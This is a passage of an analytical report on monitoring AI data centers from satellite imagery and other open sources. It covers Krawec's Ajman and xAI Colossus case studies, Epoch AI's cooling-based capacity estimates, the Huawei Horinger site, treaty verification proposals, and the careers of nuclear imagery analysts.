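She suggests that Khazna exaggerated its progress to appear ahead of schedule, and that developers may care more about marketing at the start of a project. The first explanation doesn't fit the timing well, because Khazna overstated its steelwork in the same month that it gave the later date. A careless press release is at least as likely. The second is a reasonable guess about the industry, but one site isn't enough evidence to establish it.

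Krawec uses the Ajman case to derive a sequence of steps for judging how far along a project is: site clearing, planning of the halls, foundations, steel framing, roofing, cladding, installation of power and cooling equipment, and commissioning. The images of Ajman stop at the roofing stage, so the case study doesn't test the later steps, which matter most for anyone who wants to know when the computers will start.

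### Substations and turbines in Memphis

The second case study covers a working site, the data center in Memphis, Tennessee, where the AI company xAI runs its Colossus supercomputer, with a stated 200,000 AI chips. In the Federation of American Scientists report, Krawec identifies the data center's equipment in an image from October 19, 2025.

There are three substations. The local utility, Memphis Light, Gas and Water, had published its own marked-up satellite image in July 2024, which gave the northeastern one a capacity of 8 megawatts and a planned northwestern one 150. The third, to the southeast, is about as large as the northwestern one, so Krawec infers that it can also supply about 150 megawatts. The utility's figures from May 2025 are close to this:

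- northeastern substation: 8 megawatts
- northwestern substation: 142 megawatts
- further request, for which the utility was building another substation: 150 megawatts
- total: 300 megawatts

This test is weaker than it seems because the utility had announced the extra 150 megawatts months before the image was taken, so Krawec wasn't predicting an unknown figure. The estimate also works only because the utility had labelled a substation of similar size next door. In a secretive country, an analyst could see that two substations looked alike without knowing the capacity of either. Krawec herself concludes that exact estimates may not be possible from images.

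According to Krawec, xAI was offered permits in 2024 for 15 temporary gas turbines, but photographs taken from an airplane in spring 2025 showed 35. After public complaints, xAI began to dismantle the extra turbines, and in July it received approval for 15 permanent ones. Krawec counts 12 turbines in the October image and concludes that the company was by then within its limit.

This is the study's clearest example of overhead pictures changing what a company did, but the discovery came from a flight that environmental campaigners commissioned for this purpose, not from satellites. Krawec argues that a purchased satellite image could also have shown the turbines, which is plausible given how easily she finds them in the October one. She calls the 35 turbines a clear violation, but the photographs establish only their number. Whether the turbines were a violation depends on what the permits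 covered and whether any exemptions applied. The October count of 12 turbines comes from a single day and doesn't show whether they were running or whether xAI had moved others to a different site.

Colossus is unusual in using both cooling towers and air-cooled chillers, which Krawec tells apart by the size of their fans. She also notices an unpaved lot with what are probably mobile containers, a sign that construction may have continued after the site opened. Apart from such work, a finished data center changes very little. Cars in the parking lot suggest that staff are there but don't show what the computers are doing. Krawec concludes that electro-optical images are better for following construction than for monitoring operations.

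### The disagreement with Heim and Pilz

Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz wrote a survey of the data center industry in 2023. According to Krawec, they argued in late 2024 that satellite images are of limited use for tracking the spread of computing power, because it is hard to tell from an image how many chips a data center contains, what type they are and how much power the center uses.

Krawec agrees that the images can't show chips or other indoor hardware, but says they are still valuable for checking visible equipment and construction progress, and for "broad data center capacity estimates". Ajman supports her claim about construction well. Her claim about capacity needs more care, because a site may be using less power than it can, and an analyst who counts its cooling towers from orbit can't see how fast their fans are turning.

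Estimates of capacity are also wide. Krawec doesn't calculate one from the cooling equipment herself. She cites Epoch AI's range for Colossus, roughly 200 to 500 megawatts, which includes the published 300. The next step, from power to chips, is:

- number of chips ≈ power capacity ÷ power needed per chip

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* estimates that 5,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips draw about 6 megawatts, or 1.2 kilowatts each, including their supporting equipment. At that rate, the power range for Colossus corresponds to 167,000 to 417,000 chips. The company's figure of 200,000 falls within that range, but so would 400,000.

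The type of chip adds more uncertainty. The same paper estimates that computing performance per watt improves about 1.6 times a year. Chips two years newer would therefore do about 2.6 times as much with the same power (1.6² = 2.56). If an analyst knew neither the exact capacity nor which of these two generations was inside, the highest estimate of the site's computing power would be more than six times the lowest:

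- 500 ÷ 200 × 2.56 = 6.4

Heim and Pilz are therefore largely right about chips. Krawec does suggest that an analyst could estimate the number of server racks from images taken before the roof goes on, when the foundations may show how the builders plan to arrange the rows. She had used an image of an unfinished reactor building at the CFR-600 site in much the same way. But neither data center case study includes a rack count, and a rack count would not reveal the type of chip.

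Even rough estimates can expose a large exaggeration. In January 2026, Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk's xAI Colossus 2 is nowhere near 1 gigawatt capacity* reported that satellite images showed only about 350 megawatts of cooling at a newer xAI site, far below the gigawatt Musk claimed. Even if 350 were the bottom of a range as wide as the one for Colossus, the top would be only 875 megawatts. This reasoning assumes that all the cooling is visible, so indoor chillers would weaken it, and a company trying to look smaller than it was would be harder to catch.

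The usefulness of satellite imagery depends on the rule being enforced. A promise not to build a 500-megawatt site is easy to check this way, but a limit on the computing used to train a model is harder to check, particularly if the developer spreads the work over many places. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* describes a case with 20 data centers of 5,000 H100s each. Together they would use about 120 megawatts, enough to count as hyperscale under Krawec's definition, but each would use only 6, which is below the 10 megawatts at which Koopmanschap and Barten think satellites become reliable. According to the paper, a state could probably hide each cluster. It recommends monitoring data center construction, but says it would be more useful to track the chips, starting at the few factories that make them.

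Finding an unknown site is harder than watching a known one. Krawec writes that electro-optical images are not well suited to identifying data centers from scratch, even hyperscale ones, because the buildings can be too generic. Koopmanschap and Barten, who rely on Joshua Clymer's classifier, are more optimistic. Krawec doesn't discuss that classifier and describes automated detection as still mostly conceptual, which seems too pessimistic. But the classifier's success on a sample of known data centers doesn't show how many warehouses it would wrongly flag in a search of a whole country. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of only 335 to 1,325 data centers above 10 megawatts worldwide, so they are rare compared with other large buildings.

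The two sides are closer than the original exchange suggests. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), Baker, Heim and colleagues accept satellite images as a supplement to other checks, most useful when inspectors can then visit the suspect sites. Krawec also wants images to be one element among several. The two sides still differ in emphasis, since Heim and Pilz asked how well images track computing power, while Krawec mostly asks whether a company has built what it says it has. Her reply succeeds on her own question, but on computing power it shows only that images can set loose bounds on the capacity of a large site whose location is already known.

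Baker and colleagues also mention design information verification, an IAEA practice in which inspectors check that a plant matches its declared design. The same practice could help rule out hidden rooms full of chips in data centers. Dated images from before the roof went on would be useful for such a check, although Krawec doesn't propose this use.

She does propose trying thermal infrared images, which record heat and might show whether a site is running. In March 2026, SatVu launched a satellite that can take them at a resolution of up to 3.5 meters. *Satellites reveal heat leaking from largest US cryptocurrency mining center* describes an earlier SatVu image at the same resolution, which shows where heat escapes from a working data center in Rockdale, Texas. The technique could answer part of the objection about power use, but it would not identify the chips, because Bitcoin mining centers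 like the one in Rockdale and AI data centers both give off heat.

### IAEA methods that don't measure nuclear material

Krawec also wrote a broader paper on her own, *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (2026). It goes through 24 tools that the IAEA uses to evaluate states' nuclear programs and looks for an AI equivalent of each. She takes no position on whether the world needs an "IAEA for AI". She argues that critics usually reject the idea by looking at the organization as a whole, even though some of its tools don't involve measuring uranium or plutonium and might work elsewhere.

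She judges each tool by how technically complex it is, whether it needs cooperation between countries, who would want to use it, and how soon it could be ready. The main text discusses three examples:

| IAEA tool | Proposed equivalent for AI | Krawec's rating of feasibility |
|---|---|---|
| Open Source Information System | Shared public database of AI news, research, company statements and chip shipments | High |
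| Voluntary Reporting Scheme | Developers publish more about incidents, outside audits and safety tests | Medium |
| Physical Inventory Listing | Confidential lists of all the hardware in a data center | Low |

The Open Source Information System is a database that the IAEA built for its analysts. Software searches the web for chosen keywords and adds new items twice a day, including news reports, scientific papers, company announcements and videos. It tags each item by country, facility and stage of nuclear production, and an AI model predicts how relevant the item is. Analysts then confirm or discard the items for the countries assigned to them and correct wrong tags, which takes between five minutes and an hour a day. The agency uses the remaining items in its annual reviews of states' nuclear programs. The King's College team had built a similar system for Project Alpha, in which people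 also made the final judgment.

Krawec rates an AI version highly because researchers could build it without permission from any government or company, but that does not necessarily make it effective. At the IAEA, open sources are supplementary, and they are valuable because analysts can compare them with what a state has declared and what inspectors have found. AI has no comparable declarations or inspections, so a public database would mostly collect unchecked claims. Krawec partly answers this by recommending that AI verification also combine open sources with voluntary disclosures and third-party work such as inspections, but only the open sources are available without anyone's consent.

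Her study of Ajman shows how this comparison could work on a small scale. Khazna's press releases took the place of a state's declarations, and the satellite images were the independent evidence. The study also shows a weakness of voluntary reporting, because a developer can publish a statement that is wrong or too vague to test.

Under the IAEA's voluntary scheme, states report information that their agreements don't require, such as additional trade data, and may report more often than they have to. Krawec sees an early form of this in the system cards that AI developers publish with new models, which describe a model's abilities and risks. She suggests using public pressure or the threat of legislation to get companies to add more. A formal agreement among developers would be harder, because they would first have to trust one another.

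The inventory would best answer Heim and Pilz because it would directly list the number and type of chips. Krawec rates its feasibility low because it would need a central body with the power to demand such lists, and none exists. Of the three tools, those that would reveal more are therefore generally less feasible.

The ratings are one person's judgment, and the paper gives no scoring rule that others could use to reproduce them. She probably knows the first tool firsthand, given her time at the agency and the detail about analysts' daily routine. In June 2025 she spoke at Brookhaven National Laboratory about open-source collection for IAEA safeguards.

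### Who supplied what

Krawec worked mainly in security before this work. Besides the IAEA and Google, her Federation of American Scientists biography lists the US Department of Defense as a former employer. It also lists a degree in international relations and music from Stanford and a master's in nonproliferation from King's College London, but gives no dates or job titles. She now runs Earthnote, a consulting company that analyzes open sources and satellite images for clients including US laboratories and technology companies.

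The documents make it possible to separate most of the contributions to the data center report:

- Krawec brought years of professional experience in reading satellite images.
- A fellowship at SPAR, the Supervised Program for Alignment Research, placed her on Epoch AI's data center project, where other members had collected some of the information she later used.
- A fall 2025 fellowship at GovAI, the Centre for the Governance of AI, paid for the report.
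- FAS edited and published it.

The report itself contains the strongest evidence that a nuclear method carried over to data centers. It reprints a labelled image of the CFR-600 reactor from Krawec's earlier guide, says that some of the same principles apply to data centers, and refers readers to the guide for the basics. FAS had published that guide in December 2025, so Krawec used the same approach on a reactor and on data centers within a few months, both times for FAS.

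*Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* announced Epoch AI's database in November 2025 with 13 of the largest American sites. Krawec contributed image analysis and labels to the database's public viewer, and Epoch AI gave her its images and power estimates in return. The estimate of megawatts from cooling equipment, which is the calculation most relevant to Heim and Pilz's objection, therefore came from Epoch AI. Krawec describes that calculation as outside the scope of her report.

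The funding also came from the AI field. GovAI funded the FAS report on data centers, and a third program, the ERA fellowship, supported the paper on IAEA tools. Neither publication credits a nuclear organization with funding. The two projects seem to have been connected, because the paper on IAEA tools suggests a future case study of data centers using electro-optical, radar and thermal images. The FAS report uses electro-optical images and leaves radar and thermal images for later research.

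FAS runs the Nuclear Information Project, which is known for its estimates of the world's nuclear arsenals. Krawec thanks Matt Korda, who works on that project, and Oliver Stephenson for contributing to the report and helping to get it published, but she doesn't say what either of them changed. FAS's record in this area may have made the report more credible to some readers, though no statement from a reader or official confirms this.

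FAS's other work on AI is closer to its nuclear specialty. It has held a roundtable on AI and nuclear risk, and an article on its website argues that governments modernizing their nuclear command systems should "ensure meaningful human control". The data center report, by contrast, discusses nuclear weapons only as the source of a technique and as a precedent for international checks.

The report is easy to check, which is its main strength as evidence. Krawec gives coordinates and dates for her images, and anyone can look up the Ajman ones for free. She is also open about what she can't determine. However, both of her sites were already public, and the study lacks a blind test in which she would have to pick out data centers from a set of similar industrial buildings without knowing the answers.

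There is little sign so far that others have used the method. Janosov's *Quantifying Vegetation Loss Around the Largest U.S. Data Centers* mentions the report and Epoch AI's database as part of a small but growing body of work that observes data centers from orbit. The study measures how much vegetation builders removed, which doesn't require identifying a chiller or a substation.

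## Epoch AI's data center tracking, begun outside the nuclear field

Epoch AI, the nonprofit whose database Krawec helped to label, has tracked the development of AI since 2021 and came to use satellite images for that work. Its Frontier Data Centers Hub finds large data centers, follows their construction and estimates their computing capacity, much as an imagery team does with nuclear weapons sites. If people with no nuclear experience could build the hub, AI governance may not have needed the nuclear teams for this task.

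### Who built the hub

Epoch AI launched the hub in November 2025 as a more detailed successor to its GPU Clusters database, which covers large groups of AI chips. The older database relied mainly on company disclosures and news reports, and the hub added satellite images and permits so Epoch AI could check the companies' statements independently.

Some of the same people worked on both the GPU Clusters database and the new Frontier Data Centers hub. *Acknowledgements*, by Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, lists 11 people who collected data for the database. Two of them, Yafah Edelman and Ben Cottier, presented the hub to the public, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier Data Centers Webinar and Q&A*. Konstantin Pilz is also among the 11. He and Lennart Heim argued in late 2024 that satellite images reveal little about computing power.

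The project's documented origin is an AI database and the people who maintained it. Neither the launch announcement nor the published method mentions a nuclear organization, but they also don't say what the builders did earlier in their careers, so one of them may have had nuclear experience.

Krawec is the only contributor known to have worked in the nuclear field. Her Federation of American Scientists report doesn't give dates for her fellowship on the project, so she may have joined before the launch. But she is documented as working on the images, not on the design of the method.

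The news site 404 Media calls Epoch AI's data center tracking open-source intelligence in its article *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*. The term fits, since Epoch AI draws mostly on material that anyone can obtain.

### Finding the sites

Epoch AI learns of most data center sites from company announcements, news reports, social media or other databases, according to its *Methodology*. For example, after reading that Amazon had data centers in Madison County, Mississippi, its researchers looked through the county on Google Earth and noticed a large area of freshly cleared land. They then compared the buildings there with an Amazon data center they had already identified in Indiana.

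That search was much easier than the one CNS and its partners made for missile factories, because the researchers knew the county and the owner and had seen the owner's other buildings. The base rate was also high because they were searching a single county that definitely contained a data center.

Once the researchers have a location, they use free Sentinel-2 images to see when builders clear the land and put on roofs. They buy sharper images, ideally with pixels of 30 centimeters or less, to count the fans on each cooling unit. This resembles the nuclear analysts' tipping and cueing, but Epoch AI doesn't say it took the idea from them. Epoch AI sometimes adds video or thermal images from drones, which help show whether a site is operating.

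Permits provide much of the information missing from the images. An American data center normally needs an air quality permit for its diesel backup generators, and the application may list the number of generators, their power and the number of buildings planned. The generators' total capacity is often close to the most power the site can use, but Epoch AI warns that it can be much lower, especially at the largest sites. Nuclear analysts seldom have such records for a secret site.

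The hub had grown from its original 13 sites to 86 by September 2026, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, and Epoch AI's *Data centers* counts 99. Epoch AI estimated on December 3 that the hub included 46% of the world's deployed AI computing capacity, with a 90% range of 30% to 79%. The range is wide partly because the world total is an estimate based on chip sales.

The missing half may not be hidden, since Epoch AI prioritizes large sites and mostly leaves out those that opened before 2024. But an inspector enforcing a limit on total computing power would have to account for that half too, and Epoch AI acknowledges that many sites below 100 megawatts could add up to a significant amount.

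Commercial firms also track data centers. In *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom*, Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi (2026) describe SemiAnalysis's new model of more than 1,000 data center facilities in China. They put the country's capacity at over 24 gigawatts and say that earlier published estimates differed by a factor of 15. SemiAnalysis counts data centers of every kind, so its total can't be compared directly with Epoch AI's.

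### From cooling fans to computing power

The central calculation in Epoch AI's method comes from engineering. Nearly all the electricity that a chip uses turns into heat, so the size of the cooling system indicates how much equipment it can serve. Epoch AI collected specifications for hundreds of cooling products and fitted a statistical model that predicts a unit's capacity from features visible in an image, such as the number and diameter of its fans. The next two steps are:

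- IT power = capacity of one cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead
- total facility power = IT power × peak PUE

IT power is the power the computing equipment draws. The cooling overhead allows for heat from lights and power supplies. Peak PUE (power usage effectiveness) is the ratio of the site's maximum power draw to that of its computing equipment. Epoch AI normally assumes a peak PUE of 1.2 for large cloud companies such as Google and 1.4 for others.

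The researchers then need to know which chips are inside. Sometimes the owner has said. Otherwise, they look at which chips the company was acquiring about three months before the building opened, and estimate the number:

- number of chips = IT power ÷ (power of one chip × overhead for the rest of the equipment)

For most chips not made by Nvidia, they set that overhead at 1.74, a figure derived from an Nvidia server. Finally, they express the result in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would have the same peak performance.

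This partly answers Heim and Pilz. The images still don't show the chips, but sales records narrow down which chips they are likely to be. The reasoning could be circular, because some of Epoch AI's figures on who owns which chips come from its own study of data centers. Epoch AI says it excludes those figures when it estimates what a site contains.

#### One building at Abilene

Epoch AI compared six estimates of the total power of each building at OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, ranging from 139 to 190 megawatts. Some were direct reports of capacity, while others came from Epoch AI's cooling and chip models. The site is cooled by rows of air-cooled chillers, each with 24 fans. Epoch AI settled on 147 megawatts per building.

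A rough calculation for one building can start from that figure. It assumes a peak PUE of 1.4 and chips of Nvidia's GB200 generation, which draw about 1,200 watts each and perform about 2.5 times as well as an H100:

- IT power = 147 ÷ 1.4 = 105 megawatts
- chips = 105,000,000 watts ÷ (1,200 × 1.74) ≈ 50,000
- computing power = 50,000 × 2.5 ≈ 125,000 H100-equivalents

The same steps give about 48,000 chips with the lowest of the six power figures and about 65,000 with the highest. Epoch AI estimates the whole site at 1.02 million H100-equivalents, roughly eight times the figure for this building.

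The six sources may not be fully independent. Crusoe, the company developing the site, published both a power capacity and a chip count in its 2024 impact report. If both came from the same plan and the plan changed, both figures would be wrong. The cooling estimate is valuable because it is based on equipment the builders have installed.

#### How large the errors are

The most direct test of the cooling model comes from a Google building in Omaha, Nebraska. It has seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 meters wide, and the model gives them a total capacity of 210.5 megawatts. A permit says that the towers can handle 144,480 gallons of water a minute. By the industry's usual conversion, three gallons a minute correspond to one "ton" of cooling, or 4,396 watts:

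- 144,480 ÷ 3 × 4,396 watts ≈ 211.7 megawatts

The two figures differ by less than 1%. This strongly supports one step of the method but doesn't test the later steps, from cooling to chips. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* estimates 237 megawatts of IT power for the site and a capital cost of $9 billion. Epoch AI calculates the cost by multiplying IT power by a standard $38 billion per gigawatt, so the cost isn't separate evidence of the site's size.

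Elsewhere the model's results ranged from 77% to 118% of other estimates, such as those based on a known number of chips. This comparison probably makes the model look better than it is, because Epoch AI had adjusted it using the same reference figures. A fairer test would use sites not used in the adjustment. Epoch AI's analysis suggests that an estimate of IT power falls within a factor of 1.4 of the true value 80% of the time. For an estimate of 100 megawatts, the range would be about 71 to 140 megawatts.

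The largest mistakes come from misreading the image. At Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, the researchers mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers, and the model produced an estimate of 1.5 gigawatts. They noticed the error because the building was far too small to use that much power, but a smaller error could have gone into the database.

The current cooling model also doesn't cover Amazon's standard buildings, which show no obvious fans but can hold tens of thousands of chips.

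Krawec's main skill, recognizing equipment from above, is therefore most useful at the start of the calculation. Either a nuclear analyst or a cooling engineer might have caught the Fairwater mistake sooner.

Epoch AI also publishes dated forecasts, which outsiders can later check for accuracy. At the launch, it predicted that the most powerful AI data center of 2026, Colossus 2 in Tennessee, would reach 1.4 million H100-equivalents. Its November 2026 figures imply about 1.1 million. The C4ADS trade-data pilot had no public record of this kind.

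### Huawei's buildings at Horinger

Epoch AI's work is easier in the United States, where it can draw on permits and executives' public statements, so a Chinese site is a harder test. In *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) concluded that a Huawei campus in Inner Mongolia has about 7% of the computing capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2, the world's largest AI data center.

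The campus has three zones with nearly identical three-story buildings. A satellite image taken on August 18, 2026, showed many cooling towers and chillers on the roofs in the South zone. One building in the North zone had only three towers and a few small chillers, and its neighbor had no visible cooling. Cottier and Bye inferred that the North zone was unlikely to contain powerful AI chips and left it out. They estimated that the four finished buildings in the other two zones could supply 286 megawatts of IT power.

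Cottier and Bye next asked which buildings were running. One image showed what looked like water vapor above a cooling tower. Nuclear analysts similarly use steam to judge whether a facility is operating. In other images, some of the fans had colored "ghosts", which appear because satellite cameras record different colors at slightly different moments, so a moving blade shows up in more than one place. They concluded that three of the four buildings were operating and expected the last to open by December.

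The published figure for current IT power is lower than 286 megawatts for two reasons. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) counts only the three operating buildings, and it assumes that about 76% of the racks are in use:

- four buildings at 76% occupancy: 286 × 0.76 ≈ 217 megawatts
- three operating buildings at the same occupancy: 170 megawatts

To identify the chips, Cottier and Bye compared the opening dates with their estimates of Huawei's sales, allowing four months between sale and use. They estimated that there were about 105,000 Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 older 910B chips. A 910C has about 0.76 times the performance of an H100 (the match with the occupancy rate is a coincidence), so the newer chips provide about 80,000 H100-equivalents. The older ones bring the total to about 81,000, or about 7% of Colossus 2's computing power.

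Their 90% range for Horinger is 36,000 to 141,000. If the figure for Colossus 2 were exactly right, Horinger would have between 3% and 12% of its capacity. The gap is large even at the top of that range, so the main conclusion doesn't depend on the exact number.

The occupancy rate and the number of chips are assumptions that deserve more attention than the fans. The occupancy rate was reported for the whole Horinger New Area, not for Huawei's AI buildings. If the racks in the three buildings were full, the estimate would rise to about 107,000, or 9% of Colossus 2. Nobody outside has counted the chips. Cottier and Bye checked their number against total sales and found that Horinger would have taken about 11% of all 910C chips sold by the end of March, which is plausible, though a different share would have been too.

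The 7% also doesn't measure China's best site, let alone the whole country. Cottier and Bye say two other Chinese data centers may match or slightly exceed Horinger. Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* (2026) puts one of them at 123,000 H100-equivalents, about 50% more than Horinger.

Besides images, the study used Huawei documents, which indicated that the campus had servers designed mainly for large AI models, and a local government announcement, which helped to date the completion of the fourth building. Epoch AI could use the method in China because Huawei and the local authorities publish a fair amount about the site and weren't trying to hide it.

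### What proposals for AI treaties expect from satellites

An international agreement would have to deal with states that do try to hide data centers. Three papers on verifying such agreements reach different conclusions about how much satellites would help, and draw on nuclear monitoring to different degrees.

*Verification methods for international AI agreements*, by Akash Wasil and three co-authors, is the most optimistic. It lists satellites among ten verification methods, in a group that a country could use without the other side's permission. According to the paper, sharp images should reveal specialized cooling units and the movement of computing equipment, and infrared images should expose visually concealed sites, because their heat is hard to mask. It also suggests watching for undeclared chip factories.

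This paper draws directly on open-source nuclear work. It cites Open Nuclear Network's discovery of tunneling and drilling at China's Lop Nur test site as evidence of what groups outside government can find in commercial satellite images. It also cites a 2020 work on nonproliferation by Rutkowski and Niemeyer for the use of machine learning on such images. Rutkowski is presumably the researcher who helped develop the statistical test for changes in Sentinel-1 radar images.

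Both citations support the claim that analysts can detect construction and physical change. Lop Nur is a less encouraging precedent for identifying a site's purpose, since Open Nuclear Network couldn't determine what the new tunnels were for.

Most of the paper's other precedents come from governments and treaties, including the IAEA's inspections and tamper-evident seals, the 18 inspections a year under New START, and short-notice inspections of chemical plants. Wasil and colleagues also recommend using customs data to track AI chips, but the precedent they cite is a State Department program that checks on arms exports, not the work of C4ADS.

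They acknowledge that a state could evade detection by putting a data center underground, disguising it as a power plant, spreading its chips over many small sites or pumping the heat into a large body of water. The last of these would make infrared images less useful than they hope. They propose combining methods, so that one catches what another misses. If three methods each missed half of all violations for unrelated reasons, together the methods would miss only one in eight (0.5³ = 0.125). However, the reasons would often be related. A government that hides its cooling equipment would probably also watch its staff and falsify its customs forms.

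*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, by Scher and Thiergart, gives images a smaller role because it relies more on tracking chips. Fewer than 20 plants make AI chips, and the chips are closer than the buildings to what an agreement would restrict. In 2024, more than 80% of data center electricity went to computing other than AI, so inspectors who visited every large data center would waste most of their time. They might also ask to enter sites that run a government's classified networks.

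Scher and Thiergart concede that AI data centers may have distinctive cooling, but they expect a determined state to hide the difference fairly easily. Horinger offers some evidence that the cooling is distinctive, because Cottier and Bye separated probable AI buildings there from almost identical ones by looking at the roofs, although no inspection has confirmed that they were right. The case does not test whether a state could hide the difference, since Huawei had no apparent reason to disguise the equipment.

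The argument for tracking chips is based on the structure of the chip industry, not on nuclear monitoring. Nuclear technology comes up mainly as a way to evade detection. Scher and Thiergart point out that the US Navy has at least 100 reactors, each able to produce tens of megawatts or more, so a state with such a fleet could run hidden computing on electricity that would not appear in public grid records.

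*Verifying International Agreements on AI*, by Baker and colleagues, takes a position between the two. It uses satellite images to supplement other checks and borrows its design checks from the IAEA. The proposals therefore draw more on official inspectors than on groups like CNS, and only Wasil and colleagues are known to cite one of the open-source teams.

### Training spread over many sites

Distributed training is the most serious technical problem for monitoring AI by satellite. Developers usually train a large model in one place because thousands of chips have to exchange results constantly. But they can also split the training across sites by giving each site a copy of the model and different data, then combining the updates. Google trained an early version of Gemini across several data centers, using groups of 4,096 chips. Scher and Thiergart cite outside estimates of 12 to 19 groups,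 or about 49,000 to 78,000 chips in all. Newer techniques let sites exchange updates less often, so slower connections are enough.

Such techniques would make it practical to train a model across Scher and Thiergart's 20 hidden sites, each too small for satellites to identify reliably. They argue that a government could afford this even if splitting the work raised the cost by 30%.

But more sites also mean more chances of discovery. If each of the 20 had an independent 10% chance of being found, the chance that at least one came to light would be high:

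- 1 − 0.9²⁰ ≈ 88%

At 2% per site, it would be only 33%. Both figures are optimistic, because concealment that works at one site would probably work at the others. Finding one building with 5,000 chips also would not show that it belonged to a larger project. To show that, inspectors would need records from the chips or the network, or someone willing to talk.

Technical progress makes small sites more useful. Scher and Thiergart cite estimates that better algorithms reduce the computing needed for a given level of ability about threefold each year, while chips do about 1.6 times as much work per watt. If both trends continued, the power needed to train a model of fixed ability in the same time would fall almost fivefold a year:

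- today: 100 megawatts
- after one year: 100 ÷ (3 × 1.6) ≈ 21 megawatts
- after two years: 21 ÷ 4.8 ≈ 4 megawatts

Epoch AI found that the record for IT power at a single AI data center had doubled every ten months since mid-2024. Satellites are better suited to enforcing a limit on the largest projects of the day than a permanent ban on models above some fixed level of ability, because the largest sites are becoming easier to see, while a site capable of breaking the ban could be too small to pick out within a few years.

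## Training and later careers of the analysts

Christina Krawec moved from analyzing images of reactors to analyzing images of data centers, and she lists both nuclear risk and AI governance among her specialties and interests. None of the analysts who wrote the CNS, ONN and C4ADS imagery and trade-data studies is known to have made a similar move, but most of their later jobs are unknown.

### Where 23 authors went

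The count covers 23 people who wrote nine publications. Fourteen of them worked on five papers that CNS published between December 2017 and January 2019. One was Hanham and colleagues' report on the crowdsourcing site Geo4Nonpro. The other four were a series on finding uranium mines and mills from space, which ended with *Eyes on U* by Liu, Rodgers and colleagues (2019).

Six more people wrote for ONN. Their publications are the 2022 radar paper *Usage of Synthetic Aperture Radar Data for Nuclear Fuel Cycle Monitoring*; a set of slides by Shin, Degtyarev and colleagues, *Harnessing Satellite Imagery Analysis for CTBT Verification*; and a 2023 paper by Shin, Bedenko and Podvig on a mock inspection, *Use of Satellite Imagery in Support of On-site Inspections*. The count excludes Pavel Podvig, who worked for the UN disarmament institute UNIDIR, and does not cover the 2024 study of test sites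 that ONN carried out with VERTIC. The last three people are Arterburn, Dumbacher and Stoutland, who wrote the report on the C4ADS pilot.

| Latest documented post | CNS papers | ONN papers | C4ADS pilot | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear research or policy | 2 | 4 | 1 | 7 |
| Government or national laboratory | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Imagery or data company | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| AI company | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
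| AI governance | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Not traced | 11 | 2 | 1 | 14 |
| Total | 14 | 6 | 3 | 23 |

Of the seven analysts in nuclear work, Jeffrey Lewis is now at Stanford and was still publishing on North Korean enrichment in 2025. Catherine Dill directs operations at the Council on Strategic Risks, a Washington think tank, and contributes to its nuclear projects, according to RUSI's *Catherine Dill*. Dumbacher is at the Council on Foreign Relations. The other four are at Open Nuclear Network (ONN). Shin and Fowler listed it as their affiliation in a submission to a test-ban conference. Laderman is a senior analyst there, according to 38 North's *Sarah Laderman*, and Nikita Degtyarev is a research coordinator, according to the network's *ONN at the 2025 International Press Institute World Congress*.

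Eight of the nine people with a known post still worked on weapons, including the one in government, whose post is in arms control. This may overstate the field's stability, because four of the nine had stayed at ONN and some of their work is recent. The other five had changed employers since they published, and three of them remained in nuclear policy research.

The zeros in the table are weak evidence about how many of the 23 authors now work in AI governance. The 14 untraced authors may well have public biographies, and any of them could be working in the field, so the share could be anything from none to 61% (14 ÷ 23). The nine known cases aren't a random sample, since senior people and current ONN staff are overrepresented. Even a random sample of nine would include no one in AI governance about one time in 20 if the true share were 28% (0.72⁹ ≈ 0.05).

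Choosing people by their publications also misses many of those who did the machine learning. OmniSci named no analyst when it announced the search for North Korean missile sites, so the center's best-known machine-learning project adds nobody to the count. Arterburn and colleagues don't say who trained their models. Engineers are the people most likely to be missing, and an engineer who can build an autoencoder probably has more offers from AI companies than a specialist in Korean missiles does.

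The result also depends on a few decisions about categories. Palantir, which Arterburn joined, appears in the table as a data company, but it also sells AI software. Yanliang Pan, who writes on both open-source monitoring and AI governance at CNS, wrote none of the nine publications, but adding Pan would change the result from none in nine to one in ten.

There is no comparison group either. Testing whether work on satellite images or trade data makes people more or less likely to move into AI governance would require following similar analysts who never did such work, such as treaty specialists who graduated in the same years. If 2% of that group had moved into AI governance, finding nobody among nine imagery and trade-data analysts would be unsurprising.

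### Different routes through the field

Melissa Hanham moved from outside monitoring at CNS and ONN to the US State Department, where she works under the name Melissa Ullom. In 2024 she was senior adviser for verification and compliance in its arms control bureau, according to The Citadel's *OSINT Conference 2024 Guest Speakers*. Her responsibilities included the adoption of verification technologies for current and future treaties, and the department's annual report to Congress, which gives the US government's conclusions on whether states are complying with arms control agreements. At CNS she could only gather evidence on such questions.

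Marcy Fowler moved the other way, from an official body to a private one. She began as a web developer and technology trainer, then spent nearly a decade at the IAEA, where she analyzed open sources and trade data and was a designated inspector. She was also the product owner for two of the agency's analytical systems, working with developers from the first concept through to training the analysts who would use the software. Open Nuclear Network's *Marcy R. Fowler* lists her current title as deputy director. She has stayed in nuclear work, although her experience in field inspection, document analysis and software management makes her, on paper, one of the people in these teams best prepared to check an AI agreement.

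Arterburn and Dumbacher published their report in January 2021. At the time, Arterburn ran the counterproliferation program at C4ADS, which focused on China, North Korea, Iran and Pakistan, and Dumbacher was a senior program officer for technology and nuclear security at NTI. Arterburn later moved to Palantir. Dumbacher, who had already written with Stoutland about digital technology in the modernization of US nuclear weapons, continued to study how new technology affects those weapons. Her subject now overlaps with AI policy, but she came to it through nuclear policy rather than through the pilot's models.

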